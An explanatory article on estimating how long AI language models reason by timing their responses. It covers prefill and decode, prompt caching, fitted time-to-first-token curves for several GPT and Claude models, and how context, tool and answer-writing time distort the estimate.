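# Response latency as a measure of how much an AI system reasons

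## What happens between a prompt and an answer

Response latency is the time between sending a request to an AI system and receiving its reply. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, spends some of that time processing the request and some writing new text. Many current models write out working before they answer, breaking the problem down and considering different approaches, and the companies that run them often hide this working. An observer who cannot read it can still time the reply, and a long wait looks like a sign of a lot of reasoning.

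Suppose two requests each take thirty seconds. The first contains the full text of a long novel and asks whether the narrator survives, and the model answers "No". The second is a one-line logic puzzle, and the model generates thousands of words of hidden reasoning before giving a short answer. The model spends nearly all of the first wait reading and nearly all of the second reasoning. An observer could subtract the reading time from each total, but how much the remaining time reveals about the reasoning depends on what else it includes.

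### Before the first token

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one. A prompt usually contains more tokens than the user typed. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the text before a new message may include a hidden system message from OpenAI, definitions of the tools the model can call, instructions from the application's developer, and the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results.

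Requests as lopsided as the two above are common. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) summarises logs from production services. In a 2024 log of coding requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median output had 8. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite imbalance in 100,000 problems sampled from a reasoning dataset released by Meta, where 77% of the prompts were 50 to 150 tokens long and 45% of the responses exceeded 5,000 tokens.

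The request first travels over the network to the provider, whose software picks a machine for it, and it may then wait in a queue until that machine has room. Network, routing and queueing delays together make up the serving overhead. An overloaded scheduler can add to this overhead by making a request queue, even if the request needs no more computation than before, according to *Time to first token*, a glossary entry from the AI hardware benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis.

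The machine first checks its prompt cache for stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. It then computes whatever is missing in a phase called prefill, in which the model processes the input tokens before it writes anything. A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies a numerical representation of every token by large tables of numbers, the model's weights. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, a layer can process all the tokens at once, in a few multiplications of very large matrices. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory is then used for hundreds or thousands of tokens. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, and because their speed limits the speed of prefill, engineers call prefill compute-bound.

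Prefill produces the first output token and the key-value store (usually called the "KV cache"), which holds a set of numbers for every token of the prompt at every layer. To process a new token, the model compares it with each earlier token's key, then draws most heavily on the values of the tokens that match best. The keys and values of old tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server computes them once and keeps them. Arif and colleagues put the store at about 328 kilobytes per token for a model with 70 billion weights, so 10,000 tokens occupy more than three gigabytes.

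A prompt cache is this same store, kept after the request ends so that a later request can use it. The later prompt has to match from the first token because, as Yan and Zhang explain in *Mirage* (2026), a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If one word near the top changes, the keys and values stored for everything after it can't be reused. The request also has to reach a machine that still holds the entry; OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines and lets them expire. When both conditions are met, the model skips the matching part and processes only what is new. A second question about the novel could then come back in a small fraction of the thirty seconds that the first one took. Caching shortens only the prefill and does not change how the model generates its output.

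### Writing one token at a time

After prefill, the model generates output tokens one at a time in a phase called decode. Ordinary decoding cannot produce them in parallel because each token is part of the input for the next. For each token, the chip must read the weights and the key-value store from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with them.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) illustrates the imbalance with a model of 7 billion weights, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's A100 chip can move 2,039 gigabytes per second out of its memory, so one pass over the weights takes about 7 milliseconds, and a lone user cannot get more than about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second. Memory traffic usually limits the speed of decode, leaving the arithmetic units mostly idle. Operators recover part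 of the lost capacity by batching, which uses one pass over the weights to serve many users' requests. Batching helps less with the key-value store because, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the chip must read a separate one for each request. As a result, a model takes much longer to write a token than to read one.

In a reasoning model, much of the output consists of reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its answer to work on the problem and which make up its chain of thought. Decode produces them like any other output, and customers pay for them as output. OpenAI says there can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a request with 75 input tokens leads to 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens.

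Some of OpenAI's models can produce visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and the company suggests that developers ask for a short preamble when they want something to appear on the screen sooner. A model may also call a tool, for example by writing a request to a search engine, and stop generating while the search runs. The result then joins the context and needs its own prefill before decode can resume, so one question can pass through both phases several times. The last stretch of decode produces the rest of the answer tokens, which the system sends over the network either as the model generates them, called streaming, or all together at the end.

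### How the times add up

Time to first token is the number of seconds from sending a request to receiving the first token of any kind. From then on, the only time left to count is the gaps between tokens. For a reply of N tokens, Yan and Zhang give the standard identity:

response time = time to first token + (g₂ + g₃ + … + g_N)

Here g₂ is the gap between the first and second tokens, and so on up to the last. If the observer receives every token as the model generates it, the first term covers the serving overhead and the prefill, and the sum in brackets covers the decode.

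SemiAnalysis describes time to first token in plain English as the "thinking…" pause, which is easy to misread because its technical definition consists of queueing, prompt processing and routing, before the model returns any token. If the provider doesn't stream the reasoning tokens, the pause an observer sees also includes the time spent generating them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services, therefore has a separate entry in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* for time to first answer token, the wait until the visible answer begins.

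Suppose a model generates the token counts in OpenAI's example, with the 162 remaining tokens as the answer, and takes half a second to produce its first token and 20 milliseconds for each one after it. If the provider streams everything, the first token arrives after 0.5 seconds, the first answer token after about 21 seconds and the last token after 24.2 seconds. If the provider withholds the reasoning, the first token to arrive is the first answer token, so time to first token rises from 0.5 seconds to about 21, although the servers do the same work and the reply is complete at the same moment. The identity holds in both cases, provided that N counts the tokens received by the person timing the reply.

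### Who can observe which times

Observers differ widely in what they can time. An API customer, a developer whose software sends requests through the provider's application programming interface (API), can time more than a chat user but less than the operator of the servers.

| | Chat user | API customer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total response time | yes | yes | yes, apart from the network |
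| Time to first token | roughly, from the screen | yes, if the reply streams | yes, apart from the network |
| Gaps between visible tokens | roughly | yes, if the reply streams | yes |
| Gaps between hidden reasoning tokens | no | no | yes |
| Counts of input, cached and reasoning tokens | usually not | where the provider reports them | yes |
| Queueing, prefill and decode separately | no | no | yes |

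OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a field, returned with each response, that gives the time OpenAI took to process the request. API customers can compare this with the total time they measure themselves to help separate out network delay, but the field is a single number that does not split prefill from decode. Customers whose own software runs the tools can time those too, and Artificial Analysis excludes tool running time from its totals.

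With the response, OpenAI reports how many input tokens it charged at the cached rate and how many reasoning tokens the model generated. The cached token count is a billing figure, and OpenAI warns that a request that qualifies for the cached price may still not reuse the stored state or finish any sooner. The reasoning token count, where a provider reports it, measures the length of the reasoning more directly than any timing does. Latency matters most to observers who do not get that count or who want to check it against another measure.

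The text of the reasoning is harder to obtain. OpenAI does not return it but offers summaries on request. With Claude 4, Anthropic returned a summary by default but charged for the full reasoning, so the number of tokens billed does not match the number a customer can see. From Claude 5 onwards, Anthropic omits the summary unless the customer opts in.

Operators can measure separately how long a request waits and how long it runs. Arif and colleagues, who ran models on their own hardware, did this by logging each request's changes of state. Operators also have access to the reasoning tokens, so they rely less on timing. Their timings do not exactly match a customer's because the measurements start at different points. Agrawal and colleagues measure time to first token from when the request arrives at the server, whereas Artificial Analysis measures it from when its test machines, in a Google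 data centre region in the central United States, send the request. The Artificial Analysis figure therefore includes network time and would change if the machines were somewhere else.

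## How long a model takes to read its context

A model takes longer to read a longer prompt, and the time can grow faster than the prompt's length because prefill combines two kinds of work.

A model does two kinds of work to read its context. The first is multiplication by the weights. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, wherever the token is in the prompt, so this work grows linearly with the prompt's length. Much of it happens in the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's numbers separately. The second is attention, in which the model compares a token with the ones before it. In full attention, every token attends to all earlier ones, so the tenth token has nine comparisons and the ten-thousandth has 9,999. A prompt of n tokens therefore needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This growth is quadratic, which means that doubling the prompt's length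 roughly quadruples the comparisons.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a formula for counting the arithmetic:

operations per token = 2N + 2(k + v) × heads × layers × earlier tokens

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and k and v are the lengths of a key and a value. Heads are separate sets of comparisons that a layer runs in parallel.

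*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) lists the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights: 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. With these figures, the formula gives 140 billion operations per token for the weights, plus about 2.6 million for attention to each earlier token. A token has on average half the prompt before it, so attention and the weights require equal numbers of operations in a prompt of about 107,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, attention makes up about 55% of the operations, and doubling the prompt to 256,000 tokens would multiply the total by 3.1.

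Timings on real hardware follow the same pattern. *SIFT* (Sanovar and Taneja, 2026) breaks down the time to first token for MiniMax M2.5, an open model, on four Nvidia H200 chips. Attention took 11% of that time at 8,000 tokens, 47% at 64,000 and 63% at 127,000. In a small model the weights take less computation, so attention dominates at shorter lengths. *VSPrefill* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, attention took 58 seconds at 256,000 tokens, or 90% of the time to first token. At a million tokens it took over an hour. If the time had grown with the square of the length, it would have been only about 15 minutes, so something besides the number of comparisons must have slowed the longest run.

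The quadratic part of prefill hardly matters for shorter prompts. *Fast Forward* (2026) found that the feed-forward layers account for most of the time at short and moderate lengths in Llama-3.1-8B. *Denoising Surface* (2026) fitted both a straight line and a quadratic curve to prefill measurements for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, and kept the straight line because the curve was only slightly more accurate. That test used a diffusion language model, which refines many output tokens at once, but its prefill also has a linear and a quadratic part.

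### Shrinking the quadratic part

Model designers have three main ways of avoiding most of the comparisons between tokens. One is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the tokens just before it. Once the prompt is longer than the window, each further token takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows linearly with the prompt's length.

Sparse attention lets a token attend to any part of the prompt but computes only some of the comparisons between tokens. *RBS-Attention* (2026) describes a version that divides the prompt into blocks, selects the pairs of blocks that seem to matter and skips the rest. The selection must take less time than it saves, and it must not discard a block that the answer depends on.

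*Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes how linear attention replaces the growing key-value store with a table of numbers of constant size. The model updates this table with each token, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth.

Many recent models mix these methods with full attention. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 all keep full attention in a minority of their layers. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 keep it in one layer in four, which divides the quadratic term by four. The same change to Llama-3-70B would raise the context length at which the quadratic and linear terms are equal from about 107,000 tokens to about 430,000, if the replacements for full attention took almost no compute.

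Anyone can look up the design of an open model, but Epoch AI says it knows little about the architecture of the closed models that most people use. That leaves outsiders to learn about closed models by timing them.

### Epoch AI's measurements

In 2026 Epoch AI measured how time to first token grows with prompt length in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. It ran the study because OpenAI doubles its input price for requests over 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

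To measure prefill time with as little else included as possible, the researchers switched reasoning off, had the model answer with the single word "OK", and checked that no response had used reasoning tokens. Every prompt began with the same passage of about 2,050 tokens, which the provider had already cached. A 16-digit number followed, different in each request, so that the cache could not match anything after it. The rest of the prompt was between 48,000 and 898,000 tokens of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and then the instruction to answer "OK".

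Epoch AI included the cached passage to reduce noise. Timings varied a great deal in early runs on Claude without caching, and adding the passage cut the typical deviation for Sonnet 5 at 250,000 tokens from 0.35 seconds to 0.11. Epoch AI suspects that the shared beginning sends all the requests to the same machines, but it did not test this.

Requests went out one at a time over a single connection, in blocks that contained each prompt length once in shuffled order, so a few minutes of slow service would affect short and long prompts alike. The number of requests ranged from 30 for Sol to 112 for Sonnet 5. Each measurement ran from just before the request was sent to the first visible text, so the times include serving overhead.

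To each model's times the researchers fitted the curve

seconds = a + bx + cx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The constant a covers whatever does not depend on length, b reflects the linear work and c the quadratic. They also fitted a straight line, which leaves out the last term. For the Claude models the extra term did not improve the fit enough to justify itself, so the table gives their straight lines. It also includes GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI measured later.

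| Model | a | b | c | Seconds at 50,000 tokens | Seconds at 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 1.2 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 12.94 | none | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.60 | 21.79 | none | 2.7 | 20.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 2.5 | 27.3 |

For Sol at 50,000 tokens, x is 0.05 and the three terms add up to 0.59 + 0.58 + 0.03 = 1.2 seconds. At 850,000 tokens they add up to 0.59 + 9.83 + 7.53, or about 18 seconds, and the quadratic term has grown from a negligible share of the total to two-fifths. Sonnet 5 takes almost the same time as Sol at 50,000 tokens, 0.49 + 0.65 = 1.1 seconds, but only 0.49 + 11.00 = 11.5 seconds at 850,000. Ten thousand extra tokens add 0.13 seconds for Sonnet 5 at any prompt length, while for Sol they add 0.14 seconds to a prompt of 100,000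 tokens and 0.32 seconds to a prompt of a million.

Terra's reading time rises increasingly steeply as the context grows, but at 850,000 tokens the model is about as fast as Sonnet 5 and much faster than Opus 5.

Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models than in the GPT models. There is good evidence that Sonnet 5's line is nearly straight, since the 95% interval for the quadratic term c runs from −1.2 to 1.3, compared with 9.0 to 13.0 for Sol. The interval for Opus 5 runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which is wide enough to include a quadratic term almost as large as Sol's. Timing alone can't establish the cause, because a provider could flatten its curve by giving longer prompts more chips, without changing the model.

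Newer versions can have different curves. GPT-6 Sol closely follows GPT-5.6 Sol, taking 1.3 seconds at 50,000 tokens and 17.4 at 850,000. GPT-6.1 Sol takes 2.3 seconds at 50,000 tokens but 15.1 at 850,000, and its c is 59% lower. Using GPT-6 Sol's curve for GPT-6.1 Sol would therefore underestimate the time by about one second at 50,000 tokens and overestimate it by about two at 850,000.

### Delays that can only add time

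The times scatter asymmetrically around these curves, because a busy queue or a slow route can add seconds to a request, but prefill can't finish before the chips have done the arithmetic. An ordinary fit treats errors in both directions alike, so a few badly delayed requests could pull the curve upwards and be mistaken for a quadratic term.

Epoch AI guarded against this by fitting each curve in three ways. Its main method assumes that the errors follow a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has thicker tails. Extreme values are less surprising under this distribution, so they influence the curve less. The method still assumes that the errors are symmetric.

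The other two methods model the delay explicitly. Stochastic-frontier regression splits each measured time into the curve's value, a small error in either direction and a delay that is never negative. It assumes that every request has some delay, and that short delays are common and long ones rare. The spike-plus-contention model allows some requests to have no delay, and estimates the probability of a delay from the data.

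All three methods find similar curvature in the GPT models and little or none in Claude's, so stray slow requests probably did not cause the difference between them. The height of the curve may still vary by method, because the last two estimate the time without the extra delay, while the Student-t curve runs through the middle of the measured times, which include it. Subtracting the curve from a total response time can therefore give different results depending on the method.

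Timings scatter much more for Opus 5 than for Sol. Epoch AI reports the scatter as the scale of a Student-t distribution, which is 0.283 seconds for Sol and 1.484 seconds for Opus 5. With the four degrees of freedom used here, the standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 0.4 seconds for Sol and 2.1 seconds for Opus 5. Opus 5 reads nearly 100,000 tokens in 2.1 seconds, so a single timing could easily be off by as much time as it takes to read a long report. These figures come from short sessions on one connection and are corrected for drift between blocks, so timings taken over days or from several places should scatter more.

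### What a cache hit saves

Apart from the short passage at the start, Epoch AI's prompts were new to the server each time. In ordinary use, much of a long prompt may already be in the prompt cache. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* compares cached and uncached requests over 2,300 runs. Caching made the first token arrive 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens, the shortest that OpenAI caches, and 67% sooner for prompts of 150,000 tokens or more.

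On Epoch AI's curve, Sol takes about 2.6 seconds for a new prompt of 150,000 tokens. A 67% saving would cut that to about 0.9 seconds. This conversion is rough, since OpenAI did not tie its percentage to a particular model. But a 67% saving is plausible, because it is less than the 77% that would be saved if Sol did no reading and took only the constant 0.6 seconds.

A cache hit falls short of that limit partly because the new tokens at the end of the prompt still have to attend to all the cached ones. Going by Sol's curve, 10,000 new tokens take about 0.3 seconds to process when 840,000 are cached, compared with 0.1 seconds on their own. The server also has to fetch the stored keys and values, which can take longer than recomputing them if they are on disk. According to Sanovar and Taneja, recomputing is faster only below 52,000 tokens for a model similar to Llama 8B on a recent Nvidia system.

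An independent test found similar savings on one large prompt and smaller ones in realistic use. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) sent 50,000-token prompts to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Caching cut the median time to first token from 4.3 seconds to 1.7. The researchers also tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, on research questions that required repeated web searches. In these tasks, the best caching arrangement cut the time to first token by between 6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 31% (GPT-4o). Caching everything, including search results, made GPT-4o 9% slower than no caching, probably because the server spent time storing text it never reused.

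The same researchers tried prompts of 500 tokens, too short for any of the providers to cache. Three models were 10% to 18% slower with "caching" than without it. Since no caching could have occurred, the difference was noise, and it was larger than the 7% OpenAI reports for its shortest cached prompts.

### Prefill's share of the response time

For short questions that need long reasoning, prefill takes almost none of the time. Arif and colleagues found that their system spent over 99% of its time in decode on reasoning workloads. *Cassandra* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that decode took 98% of the time for Llama3-8B on a consumer graphics card, even when the prompt and the output had the same number of tokens. Reasoning makes the output much longer than the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, prompts of about 220 tokens led to outputs of about 1,100 tokens from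 Llama3-8B and 5,700 from a reasoning model built on it.

Long documents with short answers are at the other extreme. Srivatsa, He and colleagues (2024) studied five kinds of workload in *Preble* and concluded that prefill significantly outweighs decode when prompts are long and outputs are short. Questions about long documents averaged 23,474 prompt tokens and 16 output tokens, and questions about videos averaged 9,865 and 4.

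How lopsided a request has to be depends on how fast the model reads the prompt and writes the output. The table below shows the share of total response time spent reading the prompt. It uses reading times from Epoch AI's curve for Sol and assumes 20 milliseconds per output token, as in the earlier example. The total includes the constant 0.6 seconds, which doesn't count as reading time.

| Prompt length | 10 output tokens | 1,000 output tokens | 10,000 output tokens |
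|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 43% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 250,000 tokens | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| 850,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 8% |

At these speeds, reading 1,000 to 1,700 tokens takes as long as writing one, depending on the length of the prompt. Reading can therefore take a small share of the response time even when the prompt is much longer than the output. The programming tasks that Srivatsa and colleagues studied averaged 3,871 prompt tokens and 190 output tokens. Reading those prompts would take about 1% of the response time if Sol's curve holds for prompts that short, which Epoch AI did not test. Even for the long-document questions, reading would take only about as long as writing.

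Caching further reduces the share of response time spent on prefill, most of all for long prompts, where prefill would otherwise dominate. In the five workloads, between 85% and 97% of the tokens in a prompt also appeared at the start of other prompts. For an 850,000-token prompt with a ten-token answer, prefill takes 96% of the time. If all but the last 10,000 tokens were cached and loading them took no time, that share would fall to about a quarter.

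## Defining thinking time as total time minus context time

The total response time of a request has five parts:

total response time = serving overhead + context-processing time + reasoning time + tool time + answer-writing time

Reasoning time is how long the model spends generating reasoning tokens, and tool time is how long it waits for tools. The sum is exact only if no two parts overlap. Thinking time in the broad sense is everything except the reading:

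broad thinking time = total response time − context-processing time

An observer needs only one estimate to calculate it, but the result still contains the overhead, the tools and the writing of the answer. The narrow measure removes these as well and leaves only the reasoning time:

narrow thinking time = total response time − context-processing time − overhead − tool time − answer-writing time

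Suppose a user gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 250,000-token archive of contracts and asks a question about it. Epoch AI's curve for Sol gives a reading time of 3.5 seconds, plus a constant 0.6 seconds that can stand in for the overhead. The model generates 500 reasoning tokens at 20 milliseconds each and makes one two-second database lookup. The table compares a 2,000-token answer with a 50-token one.

| Seconds | 2,000-token answer | 50-token answer |
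|---|---|---|
| Serving overhead | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Context processing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Tool call | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer writing | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| Total response time | 56.1 | 17.1 |
| Broad thinking time | 52.6 | 13.6 |
| Narrow thinking time | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The model reasons for ten seconds in both cases, yet the broad measure is almost four times as high for the long answer. The broad measure works best when all the answers are short, such as yes or no. When answers vary in length, the observer should also subtract the writing time. If the answer streams, the writing time is the interval between the first and last tokens. If the answer arrives all at once, the observer can estimate the writing time by multiplying the answer's token count by the model's usual time per token.

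### Timing the first answer token

*GPT-4.1 vs. Llama 4 Scout*, a 2025 comparison page from Artificial Analysis, uses a split much like the narrow measure. It divides the time for a 500-token answer into input time, thinking time and answer time. Input time is the wait for the first token, so it includes overhead as well as prefill. Thinking time is the time a model spends outputting reasoning tokens. Fixing the answer length keeps it from distorting comparisons between models. A 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer charts these times. The median was 4.7 seconds for GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, and over 40 seconds for o4-mini on its high reasoning setting.

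At that stage Artificial Analysis estimated reasoning time instead of measuring it. It divided the average number of reasoning tokens that a model generated on 60 varied prompts by the model's output speed. This gives every request to a model the same thinking time, however hard the question. The estimate also can't be used to check the token count, because it is calculated from that count.

An average is especially misleading for a model that reasons on some requests and not on others. *Decision Models* (2026) reports response times for one such system, StartLux AutoThink, on 1,000 test cases. Half the requests took 0.12 seconds or less, while the slowest 5% took 8.6 seconds or more. The mean was 2.3 seconds, about twenty times the median.

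Artificial Analysis began to measure time to first answer token and end-to-end time on each request with version 3.0.0 of its methodology, dated 3 November 2026. End-to-end time runs from sending the request to receiving the final token. For a session of several requests, it is the sum of the requests' end-to-end times.

If the provider streams the reasoning, the time to first token ends when the reasoning begins, so an observer can subtract it from the time to first answer token. This removes the overhead and prefill included in both times, leaving the reasoning time plus any tool calls made before the answer. In the earlier example with 1,024 reasoning tokens, the two times were 0.5 and about 21 seconds, so the reasoning took about 20.5 seconds.

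If the provider withholds the reasoning, both times are about 21 seconds and the difference is zero. The difference is also zero when the whole reply arrives at once, since both times then equal the total response time, and when the model did not reason. An observer therefore can't interpret a zero without knowing whether the reasoning was streamed.

A summary of the reasoning causes a smaller error, because the subtraction misses any time the model spent reasoning before the first words of the summary arrived. A visible preamble can cause a larger error if the observer's software counts it as the start of the answer, because the subtraction then misses all the reasoning that follows the preamble.

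Artificial Analysis's published averages are less useful for this purpose than its definitions. Its headline time to first token gives equal weight to prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and to a multi-turn agentic task, so it does not give the reading time for any particular prompt. Its output speed now divides the output tokens by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. In the contract example with the short answer, the speed would be 550 tokens divided by 15.1 seconds, excluding the lookup time. Estimating the reasoning time from this speed would give 13.7 seconds instead of 10, because the speed calculation includes reading time and overhead.

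Artificial Analysis still uses the calculation for one figure, "Time per Task". According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the company divides the answer and reasoning tokens by output speed instead of timing the evaluation runs. Independent evidence of how long a model reasoned therefore has to come from the measured times.

### Four ways to estimate the reading time

Any error in the estimated context-processing time causes an equally large error in the thinking time. An error of one second hardly matters if the model reasoned for a minute, but if it reasoned for only one second, the same error can make the thinking time come out as zero or two seconds. There are four practical ways to estimate context-processing time.

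An operator can log timestamps when prefill starts and ends, which separates prefill time from queueing and decoding time. The interval may still be an overestimate if the machine works on other users' requests in between. Customers can't make this measurement, and the processing time that OpenAI returns with a response combines prefill and decoding.

Labels in logs also need checking. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent logs hosted by the University of Washington, defines "LLM generation" as the time from the latest input event to the last model output. That interval includes network, queue and prefill time, so anyone who treated it as pure decode time would count prefill as reasoning.

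A customer who receives the full reasoning can use the time to the first streamed reasoning token as an estimate of context time. This time comes from the same request as the total, so a delay in the queue adds equally to both and cancels out in the subtraction. It also includes the overhead and the generation of one token, so subtracting it removes those too, and the result lies between the broad and narrow measures. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows responses in which blocks marked as thinking come before blocks of text, so a customer's software can also record when the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

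This method fails if the first visible token is part of a summary or of the answer. The time to first token then includes some or all of the reasoning time, and subtracting it makes the estimate of thinking time too low.

The observer can send the same prompt again with reasoning switched off, ask for a one-word answer and time the first token. This matched request gives the overhead plus the reading time, even for a model whose reasoning is hidden. But its overhead may differ from the original request's because it may have met a shorter or longer queue. Single timings of Sol have a standard deviation of about 0.4 seconds around Epoch AI's curve. If the delays are independent, the difference between two requests has a standard deviation of about 0.6 seconds. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5 is about 3 seconds. Taking the median of several matched requests reduces the part of this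 error that comes from the matched request.

Another version keeps the original question and subtracts one total response time from the other. If both answers are equally long, this removes the writing time as well. *Decision Models* includes two such comparisons, each over the same 1,000 cases:

| | Median wait, reasoning on | Median wait, reasoning off | Difference in mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
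| Qwen3.5 | 52.0 s | 0.28 s | 49.2 s |
| GPT, medium reasoning | 4.4 s | 4.0 s | 0.5 s |

Nearly all of Qwen3.5's wait came from switching reasoning on. The GPT model's wait was 4.4 seconds with reasoning on, and about nine-tenths of it remained with reasoning off, so counting the whole wait as reasoning would greatly overestimate the reasoning time. The comparison does not show what caused the roughly 4 seconds that remained.

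Such comparisons are harder to interpret when the model uses tools. *FinRetrieval* (2026) tested agents that look up financial data. Switching reasoning on raised the median time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds for OpenAI's model, but by only about 20% for the Claude and Google models. Some of the OpenAI model's extra 21 seconds could come from lookups, since a model may search differently or more often when it reasons. The observer would have to time the tools in both runs to find out.

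**A curve fitted in advance.** With a curve like Epoch AI's, the observer needs only the number of tokens in the prompt and no second request. Cached tokens have to come out of the calculation. If x is the prompt length and h the number of cached tokens, both in millions, the estimate is

context-processing time ≈ b(x − h) + c(x² − h²)

The formula leaves out the constant a because it is part of the overhead. For Sol, a prompt of 250,000 tokens takes about 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 seconds to read when 200,000 of them are cached, compared with 3.5 seconds when none are. The formula also leaves out the time to load the cached keys and values, so the true time with caching will be somewhat higher.

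A chat user who does not know the token count has to guess it from the length of the text. At 250,000 tokens, a 10% error in the count shifts Sol's estimate by about 0.4 seconds, roughly as much as single timings vary. A larger risk is that the provider changes the model or its servers after someone has fitted the curve. The observer would then need to repeat the calibration. They would also need to repeat it for prompts much shorter than 50,000 tokens, where Epoch AI's measurements begin.

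### How a matched request can spoil the measurement

A matched request has the same beginning as the request it is meant to calibrate. If the observer sends the matched request first, the server can store the result of its prefill and reuse it for the real request. The server then spends less time reading the real request than it spent reading the matched one, so the subtraction underestimates thinking time.

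Suppose Sol receives a new prompt of 250,000 tokens, reasons for two seconds and spends one second writing the answer. Without caching, the first token takes 4.1 seconds and the total is 7.1 seconds, so subtracting an accurate estimate of context time leaves the 3 seconds spent reasoning and writing. A cache hit that saves 67%, as OpenAI measured for long prompts, would cut the 4.1 seconds to 1.4.

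| Order of requests | Real request | Matched request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 7.1 s | 4.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Matched request first | 4.4 s | 4.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Real request first | 7.1 s | 1.4 s | 5.8 s |

In the second row, almost all the reasoning and writing has disappeared from the result. Reversing the order merely turns the underestimate into an overestimate, because the calibration now benefits from the cache. OpenAI says that caching can reduce latency by up to about 80%, which in the second row would give a negative thinking time. (The differences in the table come from unrounded times.)

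How easily an observer makes this mistake depends on the provider. *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* says that caching is on by default for GPT-5.6. An observer can thus make the mistake without choosing any cache setting. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, customers of its Messages API have to opt in, while its Managed Agents service always caches.

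Changing the reasoning setting can also prevent part of the cache hit. For Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock, changing the thinking budget invalidates cached prompt prefixes that include messages, but the cached system prompt and tool definitions remain usable. The error on Claude is therefore small if the long document is in a message and large if it is in the system prompt.

Putting a different number near the start of each prompt, as Epoch AI did in its tests, prevents the problem. An observer can do this for both the real and the matched request, then check that the provider reports the expected number of cached tokens for each. An observer who is timing someone else's requests can't change them, so they should add a number only to the matched request and correct the reading time for any tokens the real request had cached.

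That correction requires the cached token count of every request, because inferring a cache hit from the prompt alone is risky. In *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that partial matches no longer reliably produce hits. For models that support only automatic caching, OpenAI rounds the reported count down to a multiple of 128. This lowers the count by at most 127 tokens, which Sol would read in about two milliseconds, so the rounding makes no practical difference.

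### Removing tool time

Running tools can take far longer than reading. Qi, Abhyankar and Zhang, in *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning*, timed three systems that search the web and write reports: a research version of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5, and an agent from the software company LangChain. They gave the systems ten tasks, five long and five short, and split the elapsed time into reasoning, web search and answer generation.

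Web search took 73% of GPT-5's elapsed time on average and 50% of the LangChain agent's. In some cases it took as much as 91%. At GPT-5's average share, search would take 7.3 minutes of a ten-minute request, leaving 2.7 minutes for everything else. The broad measure would count the search as thinking, even though the model may have been idle for most of it.

Subtracting search time does not isolate reasoning time in these systems, because the remainder includes time spent writing the answer. Qi and colleagues also found that writing the final answer used most of the output tokens. In *DiffResearch* (2026), a conventional language model took an average of 39 seconds to plan the research and 60 seconds to write the report, while retrieval took 4 seconds. In that case, writing would distort the broad measure much more than the tools would.

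Ten tasks are too few to establish a typical share for web search, and other research agents divide their time differently. *DualSpec* (2026) found that model reasoning took most of the time in the agents it tested, with a smaller share for tools. An observer therefore can't correct for tool time by subtracting a fixed percentage from the total.

The share also varies greatly between requests. In SyFI TraceLab's logs of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, tools account for 61.0% of the time within requests and model generation for 37.7%. The median tool time per request is only 0.3 seconds, but the mean is 2.3 minutes because a few requests with very long tool runs make up most of the total tool time. Subtracting tool time changes little for a typical request but takes many minutes off those few, which might otherwise be mistaken for exceptionally long reasoning.

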